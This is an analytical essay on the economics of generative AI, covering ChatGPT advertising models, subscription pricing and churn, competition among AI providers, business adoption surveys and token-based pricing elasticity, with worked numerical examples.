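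Advertisers disagree about whether ChatGPT ads work yet. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that, days before OpenAI's August announcement, advertising agencies were saying on LinkedIn that they were not seeing results from the ads. Spending has at least doubled since then, which counts against the complaint. But some of the increase must come from opening the service to new countries, and companies trying the ads for the first time may not buy them again.

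For now, a subscriber brings in far more than a free user who sees ads. A Plus subscriber pays $240 a year, as much as ads bring in from 96 users at the post-Cyber Monday pace. Moving another 1 percent of ChatGPT's users to Plus would add about $2.9 billion a year, roughly as much as all of its ads bring in at that pace. The gap could be smaller in rich countries. Facebook's revenue per user in the United States and Canada was more than $200 in 2023, so an American who uses ChatGPT free could eventually earn OpenAI nearly as much as one who subscribes.

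### Who gains and who loses from ads

Ads also affect whether users upgrade. Suppose ads lower the free plan's value to the $60 user to $50 a month. The $20 plan, still worth $72 to them, is now worth $22 more than the free plan, so they subscribe. Their surplus falls from $60 to $52 a month, even though the paid plan has no ads.

Ji and colleagues study this effect in a mathematical model of one seller with a whole range of plans. For each plan, the seller chooses a quality q, a price and an amount of advertising α, from 0 for none to 1 for the maximum. Quality stands for a stronger model, more computing per answer or a higher usage limit. Users differ in how much they care about it, which the model describes with a number θ spread evenly between 0 and 1. The seller knows the spread but can't tell who is who, so it must make each group prefer the plan intended for it. A user's surplus is:

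**θ × q × (1 − δα) − price**

The term δ is the share of quality lost when advertising is at its maximum. Quality might fall because a sponsor influences a recommendation, or because users trust the answers less and hold back information the chatbot needs. Ji and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants in which 27 percent said ads would make them less willing to use personalisation.

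The seller earns the price plus advertising revenue. Advertising revenue rises with the number of ads and with the model's quality, because a better model predicts more accurately what a user wants to buy. The seller's costs rise with the square of quality.

Without ads, the half of users who care least about quality get no useful service. The seller could serve them cheaply, but a decent cheap plan would tempt customers who now pay more, and the price cuts needed to keep those customers on their current plans would cost more than the new customers bring in. Advertising makes some of the users left out worth serving because better service to them also earns money from advertisers.

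The table applies the model's formulas to the values in one of the paper's illustrations, where ads can destroy up to 60 percent of quality. The shares of users are new calculations.

| Users, from least to most interested in quality | Ads | Quality supplied, compared with no ads | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 25% | Maximum | None in either case | Unchanged |
| Next 42% | Maximum | Higher | Rises |
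| Next 18% | Some | Lower | Falls |
| Top 15% | None | Unchanged | Falls |

The top 15 percent get the same service as before but pay 5 to 8 percent more for it. As in the $60 example, ads and lower quality make the middle plans less attractive, so the seller can charge more for the top plan without prompting people to move down. On balance, users as a group end up about a sixth worse off in this illustration. The seller gains more than users lose, and Ji and colleagues prove that this holds throughout the main range of cases they study.

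Limiting ads can help users, sometimes more than banning them. In an example where ads can destroy 90 percent of quality, total consumer surplus is about 0.032 with no limit, 0.042 with a ban and 0.049 with a limit of 78 percent of the maximum. The moderate limit makes the cheaper plans more useful while leaving the seller enough advertising income to pay for them. In other cases, where some users still get no useful service, even a slight limit on previously unrestricted ads leaves users worse off, because the seller responds by cutting quality. Ji and colleagues mention one proposed restriction, a bill by US senator Edward Markey that would ban chatbot ads aimed at minors.

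In the model, advertising revenue could also grow without filling ChatGPT with ads. When computing becomes cheaper, the seller improves the service and shows some users fewer ads, but total revenue from ads can still rise because each remaining ad is worth more.

In the model, people who won't pay start with no useful chatbot, so a service with ads makes them better off. But ChatGPT's free users already had a useful chatbot without ads, partly at investors' expense, so ads make them better off only if the money pays for a better free plan or keeps OpenAI from making it worse. In the illustration above, even the users who gain from ads pay a small fee, so their plans resemble Go more than the free plan.

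The assumption of a single seller matters even more. If the $60 user can switch to a rival's free, ad-free chatbot that they value at $58, they will pay at most $14 for a ChatGPT plan they value at $72. Putting ads in ChatGPT's free plan then sends them to the rival instead of turning them into a subscriber. Such a rival is a realistic possibility. PYMNTS reports that a Google advertising executive said in January 2026 that the company had "no plans" to run ads in Gemini. Meta offers its agent, Muse, for free and intends to fund it by taking a cut of transactions. As long as good alternatives remain free, ads are more likely to help OpenAI pay for its free plan than to push many people into paying for Plus.

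## How competition and cancellations limit subscription income

Free rivals give people a reason not to subscribe, and paid rivals limit what a seller can charge those who do. Rivals also make it easier to leave. American card records suggest that sellers will find it hard to raise the last two factors in the formula for subscription revenue, the monthly price and the number of months subscribers stay.

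### The price a similar rival allows

When two companies sell similar plans, the most that either can charge a customer depends on the other's offer:

**highest price for plan A = price of plan B + (value of A − value of B)**

Ana, the keenest of the ten users in the earlier example, values the paid plan at $120 a month and would pay a single seller up to $60 to upgrade from the free one. Suppose a second company offers a paid plan for $20 that she values at $115. She will then pay the first company at most $25. If serving a subscriber costs each company $8 a month, the second can cut its price almost to $8 and still make money, and the most she will pay the first company falls to about $13. If she sees no difference between the two plans, each company has a reason to undercut the other until both charge about $8. Ana then keeps about $112 of the $120 a month that a paid plan is worth to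 her.

The $8 pays only for Ana's own use. Each ChatGPT subscriber's fee also has to support about eleven free users. If each free user costs $1 a month to serve, that takes $11 of a $20 fee before OpenAI spends anything on training its next model. A rival with fewer free users could charge less and make the same profit per subscriber, although it would need another way to find customers.

So far, competition has improved subscriptions more than it has lowered their price. ChatGPT Plus has cost $20 a month since 2023, while its models have improved greatly. Heavy users get the most for their money. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers*, developers who make full use of Anthropic's $200 plan get computing that would cost $600 to $1,500 at the company's pay-per-request prices, a discount of 67 to 87 percent.

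The trade association CCIA, which represents large technology companies, describes a market in which prices are falling and new leaders keep overtaking old ones (Jones, 2026, *New CCIA Study Finds Generative AI Market Remains Dynamic and Competitive*). Its members benefit if regulators believe this, but the card records also support the description.

### What happens when one seller raises its price

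Egan and co-authors combined their card records with a mathematical model of how people choose among AI services. *Paying AI users switch readily with retention rates of less than 50%* (Kitson, 2026) reports that, in this model, a 10 percent price increase at one service reduces demand for it by 46 percent. That is a price elasticity of about −4.6. At that rate, a company with a million subscribers paying $20 a month would keep 540,000 of them if it raised the price to $22, and its monthly revenue would fall from $20 million to $11.9 million.

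Economists use the elasticity to calculate how far above cost a company can profitably set its price:

**(price − cost) ÷ price = 1 ÷ size of the elasticity**

With an elasticity of 4.6, the most profitable margin is about 22 percent of the price, or $4.35 on a $20 plan. For $20 to be the most profitable price, serving the average subscriber would have to cost about $15.65. If it cost only $10, cutting the price to $18 would reduce the seller's margin from $10 to $8 per subscriber but bring in 46 percent more subscribers, raising profit by about 17 percent.

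OpenAI has introduced a cheaper plan but has not cut the price of Plus. This may be because serving subscribers really does cost close to $16 a month, or because OpenAI expects its rivals to match any cut, which would leave all of them with lower prices and much the same customers. The elasticity estimate may also be too high. Prices of the ordinary plans have hardly changed, so the card records contain few price rises, and the estimate probably depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Even if demand were half as sensitive, a price rise by one company alone would still lose money.

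Differences among subscribers make a price rise even riskier. Suppose 90 of a company's 100 subscribers are light users who cost $5 a month each to serve, and ten are heavy users who cost $60 each. At $20 a month, the company takes in $2,000, spends $1,050 and keeps $950. It raises the price to $22, and 46 subscribers leave. If all 46 are light users, who get the least from the paid plan, revenue falls to $1,188 but costs fall only to $820, leaving $368.

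Lisa's *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (2026) quotes Yumei Dou, founder of the AI investment firm InAI Capital, describing flat-rate plans as "squeezed from both sides". Close substitutes hold down the price, while each customer uses more and more computing. Charging heavy users by usage would relieve the pressure on costs, but it would also remove the attraction of not having to think about the bill.

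### Liking AI and liking one provider

Egan and colleagues' model separates a person's taste for AI in general from their taste for a particular company's service. Card records alone can mislead because they don't show why someone pays for both ChatGPT and Claude. That person may like every AI tool, or having one service may make the other more useful. In the second case, the companies hardly compete for that customer.

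To tell these explanations apart, the researchers adapted a method that the economist Matthew Gentzkow published in 2007 and followed the same people from month to month. The model assigns a value to each service and adjusts it when someone has both. For substitutes, the adjustment is negative:

**value of both = value of ChatGPT + value of Claude − overlap**

A person might value a paid ChatGPT plan at $30 a month and a paid Claude plan at $28. The pair would be worth $58 to them if the two did completely different jobs, but if each could do most of what the other does, the overlap might be $20 and the pair would be worth $38. Adding Claude to ChatGPT would then give this person $8 of extra value for a $20 fee, so they would buy only one.

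Egan and colleagues find that people differ a great deal in how much they like AI, but much less in which provider they prefer. People who value OpenAI's product also tend to value Anthropic's, and this overlap has grown as models have become more capable and more alike. Demand for AI can therefore be strong even though each company can easily lose its customers. A company that cuts its price gains customers mainly from its rivals, and it loses customers to them if it raises its price.

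The growing overlap is also consistent with the decline in multihoming, or paying for more than one service at once. Multihoming is still common. In April 2026, the share of consumers paying OpenAI plus the share paying Anthropic equaled the share paying any of the four companies. Rounding aside, there must be about as many overlapping subscriptions as Google and xAI customers combined.

Jonathan Gropper, a lawyer who runs a nonprofit that tracks autonomous AI systems, told Lisa that advanced users keep several subscriptions, as a mechanic keeps several screwdrivers. That may be true, but advanced users are a shrinking share of the market as ordinary households start to subscribe. This shift could also explain some of the decline in multihoming. If newer subscribers are more casual, fewer of them will want a second service, even if the services have not become more alike.

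Some evidence suggests the assistants compete less directly. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, a paper summarised by the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business, uses worldwide app-store data on seven major assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. It finds that big product launches tend to coincide with growth in the whole category, and it finds little sign that the leading assistants take users from each other. Developers who pay per request also choose different models for different jobs.

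Neither finding is strong evidence that sellers have pricing power with households. A person can install a second free app without giving up the first, so an app can gain users without its rivals losing any. Paying for a second $20 subscription is a harder decision. A market can also grow quickly while its sellers' products remain close substitutes, as happened with personal computers. Developers' preferences affect business revenue more than they affect a household's choice of a single general-purpose assistant.

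Egan and colleagues conclude that consumers will ultimately keep a large share of the value these services create, unless one company's AI models become substantially better than the others'. This prediction comes from a model and is based on the products available up to April 2026.

### How long subscribers stay

Egan and colleagues put annual retention at between 20 and 45 percent across the four providers. Kitson gives more detail on how quickly new customers leave:

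| Provider | After 1 month | After 3 months | After 6 months | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 77% | 65% | 55% | About 45% |
| Anthropic | About 65% | About 50% | About 40% | About 30% |
| xAI | About 65% | About 50% | About 40% | – |
| Google | – | – | – | Just over 20% |

The simplest way to turn these rates into income is to assume that the same share of subscribers cancels every month. If R is the annual retention rate:

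**average number of payments = 1 ÷ (1 − R^(1/12))**

At 45 percent annual retention, 6.4 percent of subscribers cancel each month, and the average subscriber makes 15.5 payments, worth about $310 on a $20 monthly plan. At 20 percent annual retention, 12.6 percent cancel each month, and the average subscriber makes eight payments, worth about $160.

New customers leave fastest at the start. Almost a quarter of OpenAI's new customers leave within one month, but only about a fifth of those still paying after six months leave in the next six. For the first year, the calculation below uses the reported retention figures and draws straight lines between them. After that, it assumes that subscribers keep leaving at the monthly rate from the second half of that year, 3.3 percent for OpenAI and 4.7 percent for Anthropic. All amounts are for a $20 plan, before costs and app-store commissions.

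| Provider | First-year income, constant rate | First-year income, reported curve | Lifetime income, constant rate | Lifetime income, reported curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $170 | $150 | $310 | $420 |
| Anthropic | $150 | $120 | $210 | $240 |
| Google | $130 | – | $160 | – |

Early cancellations lower the first year's income, but the remaining subscribers are more loyal, so the lifetime total is higher. For OpenAI, almost two-thirds of the $420 would arrive after the first year. This later income is the least certain, because it assumes that people will keep paying at the same rate for years in a market where paid plans have existed only since 2023.

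Kitson also reports retention of roughly 70 to 90 percent for established customers, compared with about 95 percent for Netflix and Spotify, but does not say what period the rates cover. If they are monthly, the AI figures are far below what the curves imply. If they are yearly, the lower end is close to OpenAI's annualized rate of 67 percent for the second half of the first year.

Low retention also raises the number of new customers a company needs to stay the same size. With 10 million subscribers and a 6.4 percent monthly cancellation rate, it needs 640,000 new subscribers every month. At 12.6 percent it needs 1.26 million, which adds up to more than 10 million in less than a year.

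The true rates are probably somewhat higher than the card records suggest. The researchers used only months in which a person made at least 20 transactions, so that they were likely to be seeing that person's main card (Nordqvist 2026, *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*). This cut the sample by more than half, to 82 million consumers. Even so, someone who switches from paying OpenAI by card to subscribing through the iPhone app can look like they cancelled. The records came from Fiserv, a payments company that employs one of the researchers as a paid consultant and has two others as unpaid members of its advisory council, but Fiserv has no obvious interest in making chatbots look hard to sell.

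Business software is a poor comparison for these numbers. Lisa notes that its sellers kept a median of 91 percent of their annual revenue in 2025, but a company that has trained its staff on an accounting package and signed a contract has much more trouble leaving than a household that subscribes to a chatbot.

### Are subscriptions getting stickier?

CBS News reports that PNC's researchers found little turnover in AI subscriptions among PNC customers and described the subscriptions as "getting stickier". This finding and the card study can both be right, though they seem to conflict.

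A provider's retention rate counts customers who move to a rival as lost. Suppose 100 people subscribe to ChatGPT and 55 have left a year later, but 15 of those 55 now pay for Claude or Gemini. OpenAI has kept 45 percent of the original subscribers, while the industry has kept 60 percent. PNC looks at whether households pay for generative AI at all, so its data are probably closer to the industry rate. That rate is the better measure for the industry's total revenue, but a company that has promised its investors growth has more reason to care about its own.

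The data also cover different periods. One-year retention measured in April 2026 can include only customers who signed up by April 2025, and later customers may be more loyal because the products have improved. PNC's finding that subscriptions are becoming "stickier" covers more recent behaviour, but it doesn't give the size of the increase. Retention could rise considerably and still be well below Netflix's.

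### New models and shifting customers

When OpenAI or Anthropic releases a better model, it wins more of its rival's customers. According to Kitson, the share of people who paid only the rival the month before and now pay the releasing company rises by about 25 percent and is still 23 percent above normal a month later.

Kitson overstates this switching by comparing it to throwing away an old pair of shoes. If ten in every thousand of the rival's customers normally switch in a month, a 25 percent rise after a release brings that to 12 or 13, or about five extra people per thousand over two months. OpenAI loses 230 of every thousand new subscribers after their first month, so most cancellations must have other causes. Some people probably subscribe to finish one project, and others find that the paid plan adds too little to the free one. Nordqvist points out that card records cannot show which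 reason applies.

Some releases matter much more than the average. Anthropic's paying customers tripled between January and April 2026, after it released Claude 4.6 in February. Its share of American consumers was 0.5 percent in April, which implies about 0.17 percent in January. Many of the new customers were probably paying for AI for the first time or adding a second service, which would fit the Maryland finding that launches enlarge the whole market. If they had all come from OpenAI, they would have been about one in seven of its subscribers.

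Subscribers will pay more for a model they consider better, as the British subscribers who chose Claude's more expensive plans did. This is good for sellers, but it also means they may switch to another company a few months later if they prefer its model. OpenAI still had almost five times as many paying customers as Anthropic in the American records, but that lead is not secure.

### Subscribers who keep paying out of habit

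In many markets, sellers of subscriptions earn a good part of their income from people who no longer want the product. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) measured this in *Selling Subscriptions* with data from a large payment card network. They studied what happens when a bank replaces a customer's card, for example because it has expired. The old card number stops working, so a subscription that would have renewed automatically ends unless the customer enters the new details.

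For all ten services in the study, cancellations were much higher in the months when banks replaced cards. A new card would make little difference if everyone still valued what they were paying for, so many subscribers had evidently stopped wanting the service earlier and had either not noticed the charge or not bothered to cancel. Einav and colleagues estimated one model in which people forget and another in which cancelling is a nuisance. They found that this inertia roughly doubles, on average, what sellers earn from a given group of subscribers.

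If chatbots follow the same pattern, only about half of the average $420 per ChatGPT subscriber would come from people who would actively choose to renew. The retention curve doesn't show whether subscribers who stay beyond six months are satisfied regular users or people who no longer notice the charge. Researchers could help separate these groups by using the retention study's card records to check whether AI cancellations also jump when a card changes.

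Inertia is therefore a doubtful source of extra income for AI companies. Observed retention rates already include its effect, and those rates are low. The effect could also shrink if regulators made cancelling easier or required people to confirm renewals. The doubling also assumes that the number of people who sign up stays the same. Some people avoid subscriptions because they expect to forget them, and sellers cannot observe that lost income.

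### What innovators usually keep

Users also kept most of the benefit from earlier technologies. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), Nordhaus estimated that innovators' share was 2.2 percent for American businesses outside farming between 1948 and 2001, slightly below Collis's figure of about 3 percent.

In Nordhaus's account, a firm that finds a cheaper way to make something earns more profit at first, because it can sell at close to the old price. Then competitors copy the method and the price falls towards the new, lower cost. By comparing productivity growth with changes in profits and prices, Nordhaus estimated that innovators initially keep about 7 percent of the gain, and that this share then shrinks by about 20 percent a year.

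An innovation worth $100 a year to society would therefore earn its inventor $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and about 75 cents in the eleventh. If the benefits continue indefinitely and each year counts for about 9 percent less than the one before, the inventor receives 2.2 percent of the total.

AI companies' revenue from American households is between 1 and 3 percent of the sum of that revenue and the estimated consumer surplus. This matches Nordhaus's result partly by coincidence, because he counted only profit above the normal return on investment. AI companies must pay for computing out of their revenue, so their share measured his way is smaller, and it is negative for a company that loses money.

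AI companies may do better than the average innovator. Nordhaus's figure covers a whole economy, including many improvements that any competent rival could copy, but few companies can afford to train a leading model. Also, if prices stayed close to running costs, no company could pay for the next generation of models, so some sellers would eventually have to merge, leave the market or find other income. The survivors could then charge more.

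A small number of sellers doesn't guarantee high prices if some of them offer cheap or free chatbots. Google and Meta earn enough from advertising to do so for a long time, even if chatbots never pay for themselves.

The 2.2 percent figure is best used as a warning about forecasts, because nobody can yet measure the equivalent for AI. If it applied to McKinsey's upper estimate of $4.4 trillion a year, innovators would earn about $97 billion a year in profit, shared among all the companies that contributed to the technology.

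### What would let sellers charge more

A seller could raise its price if its product became worth more than its rivals' and stayed that way. A company can charge $30 while others charge $20 only if most of its subscribers value its plan at least $10 a month more than the alternatives. Egan and colleagues find that consumers respond to model quality, so a lead that rivals could not match would give a company market power, but so far the leading models have converged.

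To command a higher price, a leading model would also have to be noticeably better at the tasks people give it. A household that uses a chatbot for recipes and birthday messages may notice no difference between the best model and the third best. Agents that carry out long tasks could make quality easier to see, because a failed holiday booking is more obvious than a slightly weaker paragraph. People might pay more for an agent that reliably finishes the job than for one that usually does.

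The other possibility is to make it harder for subscribers to leave. At the start of 2026, Google began to connect Gemini to people's Gmail, photos, YouTube and search history through a feature called Personal Intelligence, as Lisa describes. An assistant with access to someone's travel plans and family birthdays is more useful than an equally capable one without it. Changing services would also mean moving saved conversations and files and setting up routines again, work that Nordqvist notes is not reflected in the monthly fee.

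Suppose that switching to another AI service would take Ana an afternoon, which she values at $60. If she expects to use the new service for a year, that is $5 a month, so her present provider can charge up to $5 a month more than an equally good rival before she leaves. Companies that foresee this will compete harder for new customers, perhaps by offering several free months, and so give up part of the later income in advance. Rivals can also make switching easier by importing a customer's history.

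Google's retention figures do not yet show whether integration keeps subscribers paying. Google had the lowest annual retention of the providers in Kitson's article, but the customers in that calculation subscribed before Google introduced Personal Intelligence. If integration helps, retention should be higher among customers who joined in 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic are in a weaker position than Google because they don't own a widely used email service or photo library and need access to other companies' products. Google might also give its integrated assistant away to protect its search business. People would then have a strong reason to stay with Gemini, but Google would earn no subscription income from them, and ChatGPT Plus would have to compete with a free assistant that already had access to the user's email.

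## What businesses use and what they pay for

The forecasts place most of generative AI's value inside companies. A company that saves wages with AI can spend the money on AI, while a household that saves time gains no cash to spend. If households won't supply the trillions, business spending is the obvious next place to look.

Depending on the source, a quarter of businesses used AI in 2026, more than half paid for it, or nearly nine in ten used it regularly. The figures differ mostly because they measure different things in different groups of firms.

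### Counting the businesses that use AI

The U.S. Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey has the most representative sample. Every two weeks it goes to 200,000 businesses from a pool of 1.2 million and asks whether they used AI in any business function in the last two weeks. In the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, 24.6 percent said yes, up from 17.3 percent in November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Most of the increase came after early May, since the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the rate between 17 and 20 percent from December to early May.

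Older figures are not comparable. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives 3.7 percent for September 2023 and about 10 percent for late 2025, both from when the Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services". A bakery owner who wrote a newsletter with ChatGPT could truthfully answer no. In November 2025 the Bureau broadened the question, and the measured rate jumped to about 18 percent. The increase from 3.7 percent to 24.6 percent therefore reflects both three years of growth and the change in wording.

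Later figures may have the same problem. Because of an executive order, the Bureau has asked firms since 19 October 2026 whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). Although the form includes an explanation that this used to be called AI, some owners who use a chatbot may hesitate to say yes.

In Willison's averages of six successive surveys, 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 21 to 24 percent of firms with fewer than 50. Because large firms are more likely to use AI, the share of firms using it understates the share of workers employed by such firms. If a town has one firm with 110 employees that uses AI and nine firms with ten employees each that don't, only 10 percent of its firms use AI, but 55 percent of its workers are employed by one that does. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*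 (2026), a Census working paper, weighting firms by their number of employees raises the rate for the winter of 2025–26 from 18 to 32 percent.

Even more workers than that say they use it. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41 percent used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025. The two surveys don't cover exactly the same people, but the difference suggests that many employees use AI without the knowledge of whoever filled in their firm's Census form. Some use free plans, and others buy their own subscriptions.

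The figure of more than half comes from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment. Its economist Ara Kharazian publishes the Ramp AI Index, the share of Ramp's business customers that paid anything for AI in a given month. The index reached 56.8 percent in October, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). According to TechInformed, the payments include chatbot and coding subscriptions, usage fees and rented AI computing.

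Ramp's figure is more than twice the Census Bureau's, even though paying for AI is a narrower test than using it. The main reason must be the sample, because companies that choose a fairly new spending platform are not a random selection of American businesses. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), a post on the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog, therefore goes too far when it describes Ramp's index as showing that "more than half of all businesses" paid for AI.

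Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) argues that surveys are often unreliable and that payments are better evidence. Payments do show whether a particular firm paid, but they miss free tools and AI features inside other software, as JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* acknowledges about its own count. JPMorganChase also counts a firm as an adopter if it has ever paid for AI, so a firm that cancelled two years ago still counts as one.

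Executives report the highest rates of AI use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69 percent of firms use AI. In McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations use it regularly in at least one function. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) points out that 36 percent of those respondents work at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. A company that size counts as a user even if only one marketing team regularly uses a chatbot.

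| Source | Share | Share of what | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent Applied, from Census data | 24.6% | US businesses | Any use in the last two weeks |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | 32% | US businesses, weighted by employment | Any use in a business function, winter 2025–26 |
| Allen | 41% | US workers | Generative AI used for work, November 2025 |
| Kharazian | 56.8% | Ramp's business customers | Any payment for AI in October 2026 |
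| Yotzov and colleagues | 69% | Firms in four countries | Executive says the firm uses AI |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Nearly 90% | Survey respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function |

The Census figure is the best one for American business as a whole. But all six figures are weak guides to a seller's revenue, because they count a firm with one $20 subscription the same as a firm that spends $1 million a month.

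### From adoption to spending

In Ramp's records for October 2026, the median paying firm spent $16.32 per employee, less than the price of one ordinary chatbot plan. Firms in the top 10 percent spent $801 per employee, and the top 1 percent spent a median of $10,200. Kharazian reports that 1 percent of businesses account for 80 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue.

The table multiplies each group's rate by the roughly 135 million private-sector employees in the United States. The result is what US firms would spend in total if they all spent at that rate.

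| Group of paying firms | Per employee per month | Per employee per year | If every US firm spent this much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | $16.32 | $196 | $26 billion a year |
| Top 10% | $801 | $9,600 | $1.3 trillion a year |
| Top 1% | $10,200 | $122,400 | $16.5 trillion a year |

At the median rate, businesses would spend roughly 5 to 11 times as much on AI as American households do. That rate overstates what the typical firm spends, because most firms in the Census survey don't report using AI. To reach $1 trillion a year in the United States alone, the average employer would have to spend nearly as much per employee as the top tenth of Ramp's customers do today.

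Businesses can't all spend on AI at the rate of the top 1 percent, because the total would exceed all American wages. Kharazian describes the top 1 percent as largely venture-funded companies in technology, finance and technical services. Some probably resell the AI they buy as part of their own products. A start-up that sells a legal assistant built on Claude, for example, can increase its AI spending only as long as its customers or investors keep paying.

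Published totals cover narrower markets. Gartner forecasts $28.3 billion in worldwide spending on generative AI models in 2026. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that business spending on API access, which connects a company's own software directly to an AI model, rose from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by the middle of that year. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) cites this estimate. These sums are many times larger than a few years ago but still a tiny fraction of McKinsey's estimate of $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion in value.

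Growth has also slowed. AI spending by Ramp's customers rose 1.65 percent in October, an annual rate of about 22 percent. Engineering teams account for 72 percent of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department, but their share has fallen since the summer. Customer service's share has grown from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent. Kharazian doubts that customer service can replace programming as a source of growth, because answering customers seldom requires the most expensive models.

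Some of the money AI companies earn from businesses is existing spending moved from other software suppliers. In McKinsey's survey, 32 percent of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying a software product or feature because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools.

Competition for business customers looks at least as tough as competition for households. In October, 44.8 percent of Ramp's customers paid Anthropic and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI. Since only 56.8 percent paid any AI supplier, at least 28.6 percent paid both, which is about half of the paying firms. These customers don't need to find a new supplier when one raises its price, because they already have an account with its rival. The share paying SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent in one month.

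AI agents that worked all night without supervision could raise a firm's spending far beyond what its staff can use. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Stevens and Kharazian (2026) looked for this in the timing of usage. If agents did much of the work on their own, firms would use nearly as much AI on Sundays as on Tuesdays. Instead, usage holds steady through the working week and falls sharply at weekends, as card spending does. This suggests that the number of people at work still limits how much AI a business buys, though it doesn't rule out long-running agents, since employees may start them on weekdays and let them finish by Friday.

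### Paying by the token

A business can buy AI by the seat, paying a fixed monthly fee for each employee, or by usage. Usage is measured in tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. Sellers quote prices per million tokens, with separate rates for the text a customer sends and the text the model writes. The model's text costs more because the model produces it one token at a time. Sellers may also charge for text the model generates while working through a problem.

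Demirer and colleagues found that customers of OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, paid an average of about $1 per million tokens sent to a model and $2 to $4 per million tokens the model wrote in 2025. Suppose a shop's chatbot receives 3,000 tokens with each question, including the customer's order history and the shop's returns policy, and writes a 300-token reply. At $1 and $3 per million, each answer costs about 0.4 cents, and a million answers a month cost $3,900.

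A coding agent uses far more tokens. At each step of a task, the software sends the model the relevant files and a record of everything done so far. A task of 100 steps, with 50,000 tokens sent and 500 written at each, costs $5.15, as much as 1,300 answers from the shop's chatbot. This largely explains why engineers account for most business spending.

Sellers give a large discount on text that a model has recently processed and can reuse. If 90 percent of what the agent sends qualifies, and the discounted price is 10 percent of the normal one, the bill falls from $5.15 to $1.10. A customer that arranges its requests to get the discount can therefore spend almost 80 percent less for the same work.

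Usage pricing solves the problem of heavy users on a flat $20 plan, because a customer who uses ten times as much pays about ten times as much. It also means that a finance department sees the cost every month. About 20 percent of respondents to McKinsey's survey said that operating costs such as token fees had limited their use of AI, although most planned to invest more.

The price a business pays also depends on the job. On OpenRouter, people working on search-engine optimisation paid an average of $1.40 per million tokens sent, while those translating text paid $0.17. A translator gains little from using the best model. Sellers can charge high prices only for work where a better model makes a visible difference. The share of work that needs the best model may shrink as cheaper ones improve.

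### What a price cut does to total spending

From 2023 to 2025, the lowest price for a model as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, fell by a factor of about 1,000. Yet the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid per token barely changed during 2025, because they moved to better models that launched at about the same price as the old ones.

Whether sellers gain from falling prices depends on price elasticity, which measures how much usage rises when prices fall. If a 10 percent price cut raises usage by more than about 11 percent, customers spend more in total. Economists call this the Jevons paradox when it happens with a resource such as coal, which people burned more of as engines became more efficient.

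Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity by studying open models, which anyone with enough computing power can download and sell access to. Several companies sell the same model at different prices, so differences in quality largely disappear. Comparing different models would give a misleading elasticity, because expensive models are usually better and attract customers for that reason. The researchers tracked how usage of each seller's version changed as its price changed relative to the others. Their preferred estimate is an elasticity of −1.11, and a slightly simpler version gives −1.08.

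**new spending = old spending × (new price ÷ old price)^(1 − size of the elasticity)**

At an elasticity of 1.11, halving the price raises usage to 2.16 times its old level, so a customer who spent $100 would now spend $108. The table shows what $100 of spending becomes at this elasticity and at two others chosen for illustration.

| Price cut | Elasticity of 0.5 | Elasticity of 1.11 | Elasticity of 1.5 |
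|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | $89 | $103 | $113 |
| 50% | $71 | $108 | $141 |
| 90% | $32 | $129 | $316 |

The column for 0.5 may be more accurate for the whole market in the short run. When one seller of an open model cuts its price, much of its new business comes from other sellers of the same model. If they all cut their prices together, they don't win customers from each other, so any added usage has to be new. Demirer and colleagues therefore conclude that price cuts are unlikely to raise total spending in the short run.

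The estimate is also imprecise. Its margin of error, about 0.7 to 1.5, includes both falling and rising revenue. OpenRouter's software chooses a seller for many customers, partly on price, so some of the measured response is automatic. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers and start-ups. Two of the four researchers work for Microsoft and another works for Amazon, but both companies sell access to models, so a finding that cheaper AI would bring in more money would have suited them better.

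Ramp's figures for October 2026 show the average price per million tokens falling 21 percent in a month while AI spending rose 1.65 percent. If all the spending had been on tokens, usage must have risen about 29 percent, which implies a price elasticity of about 1.07. This is not a proper estimate, because usage was already growing and part of the fall in price came from customers choosing cheaper models. But it does show that businesses used much more AI and paid hardly any more for it. In *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* (Kharazian, 2026), Ramp's economist expects new low-cost models to threaten OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue growth among businesses.

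A seller's profit can fall even when its revenue is stable. Suppose a seller takes in $100 and spends $40 on computing. It halves its price, usage rises to 2.16 times the old level, and revenue rises to $108. If each token costs as much as before, computing costs $86, and the seller's margin drops from $60 to $22. If the cost per token also halves, the margin recovers to $65.

Demand could respond much more strongly to lower prices over several years. A company may redesign its customer service after two years of falling token prices, though not after a single cut. Demirer and colleagues allow for this possibility, and the enormous growth in usage over the same period is consistent with it. But no one can yet separate the effect of lower prices from that of better models, which arrived at the same time.

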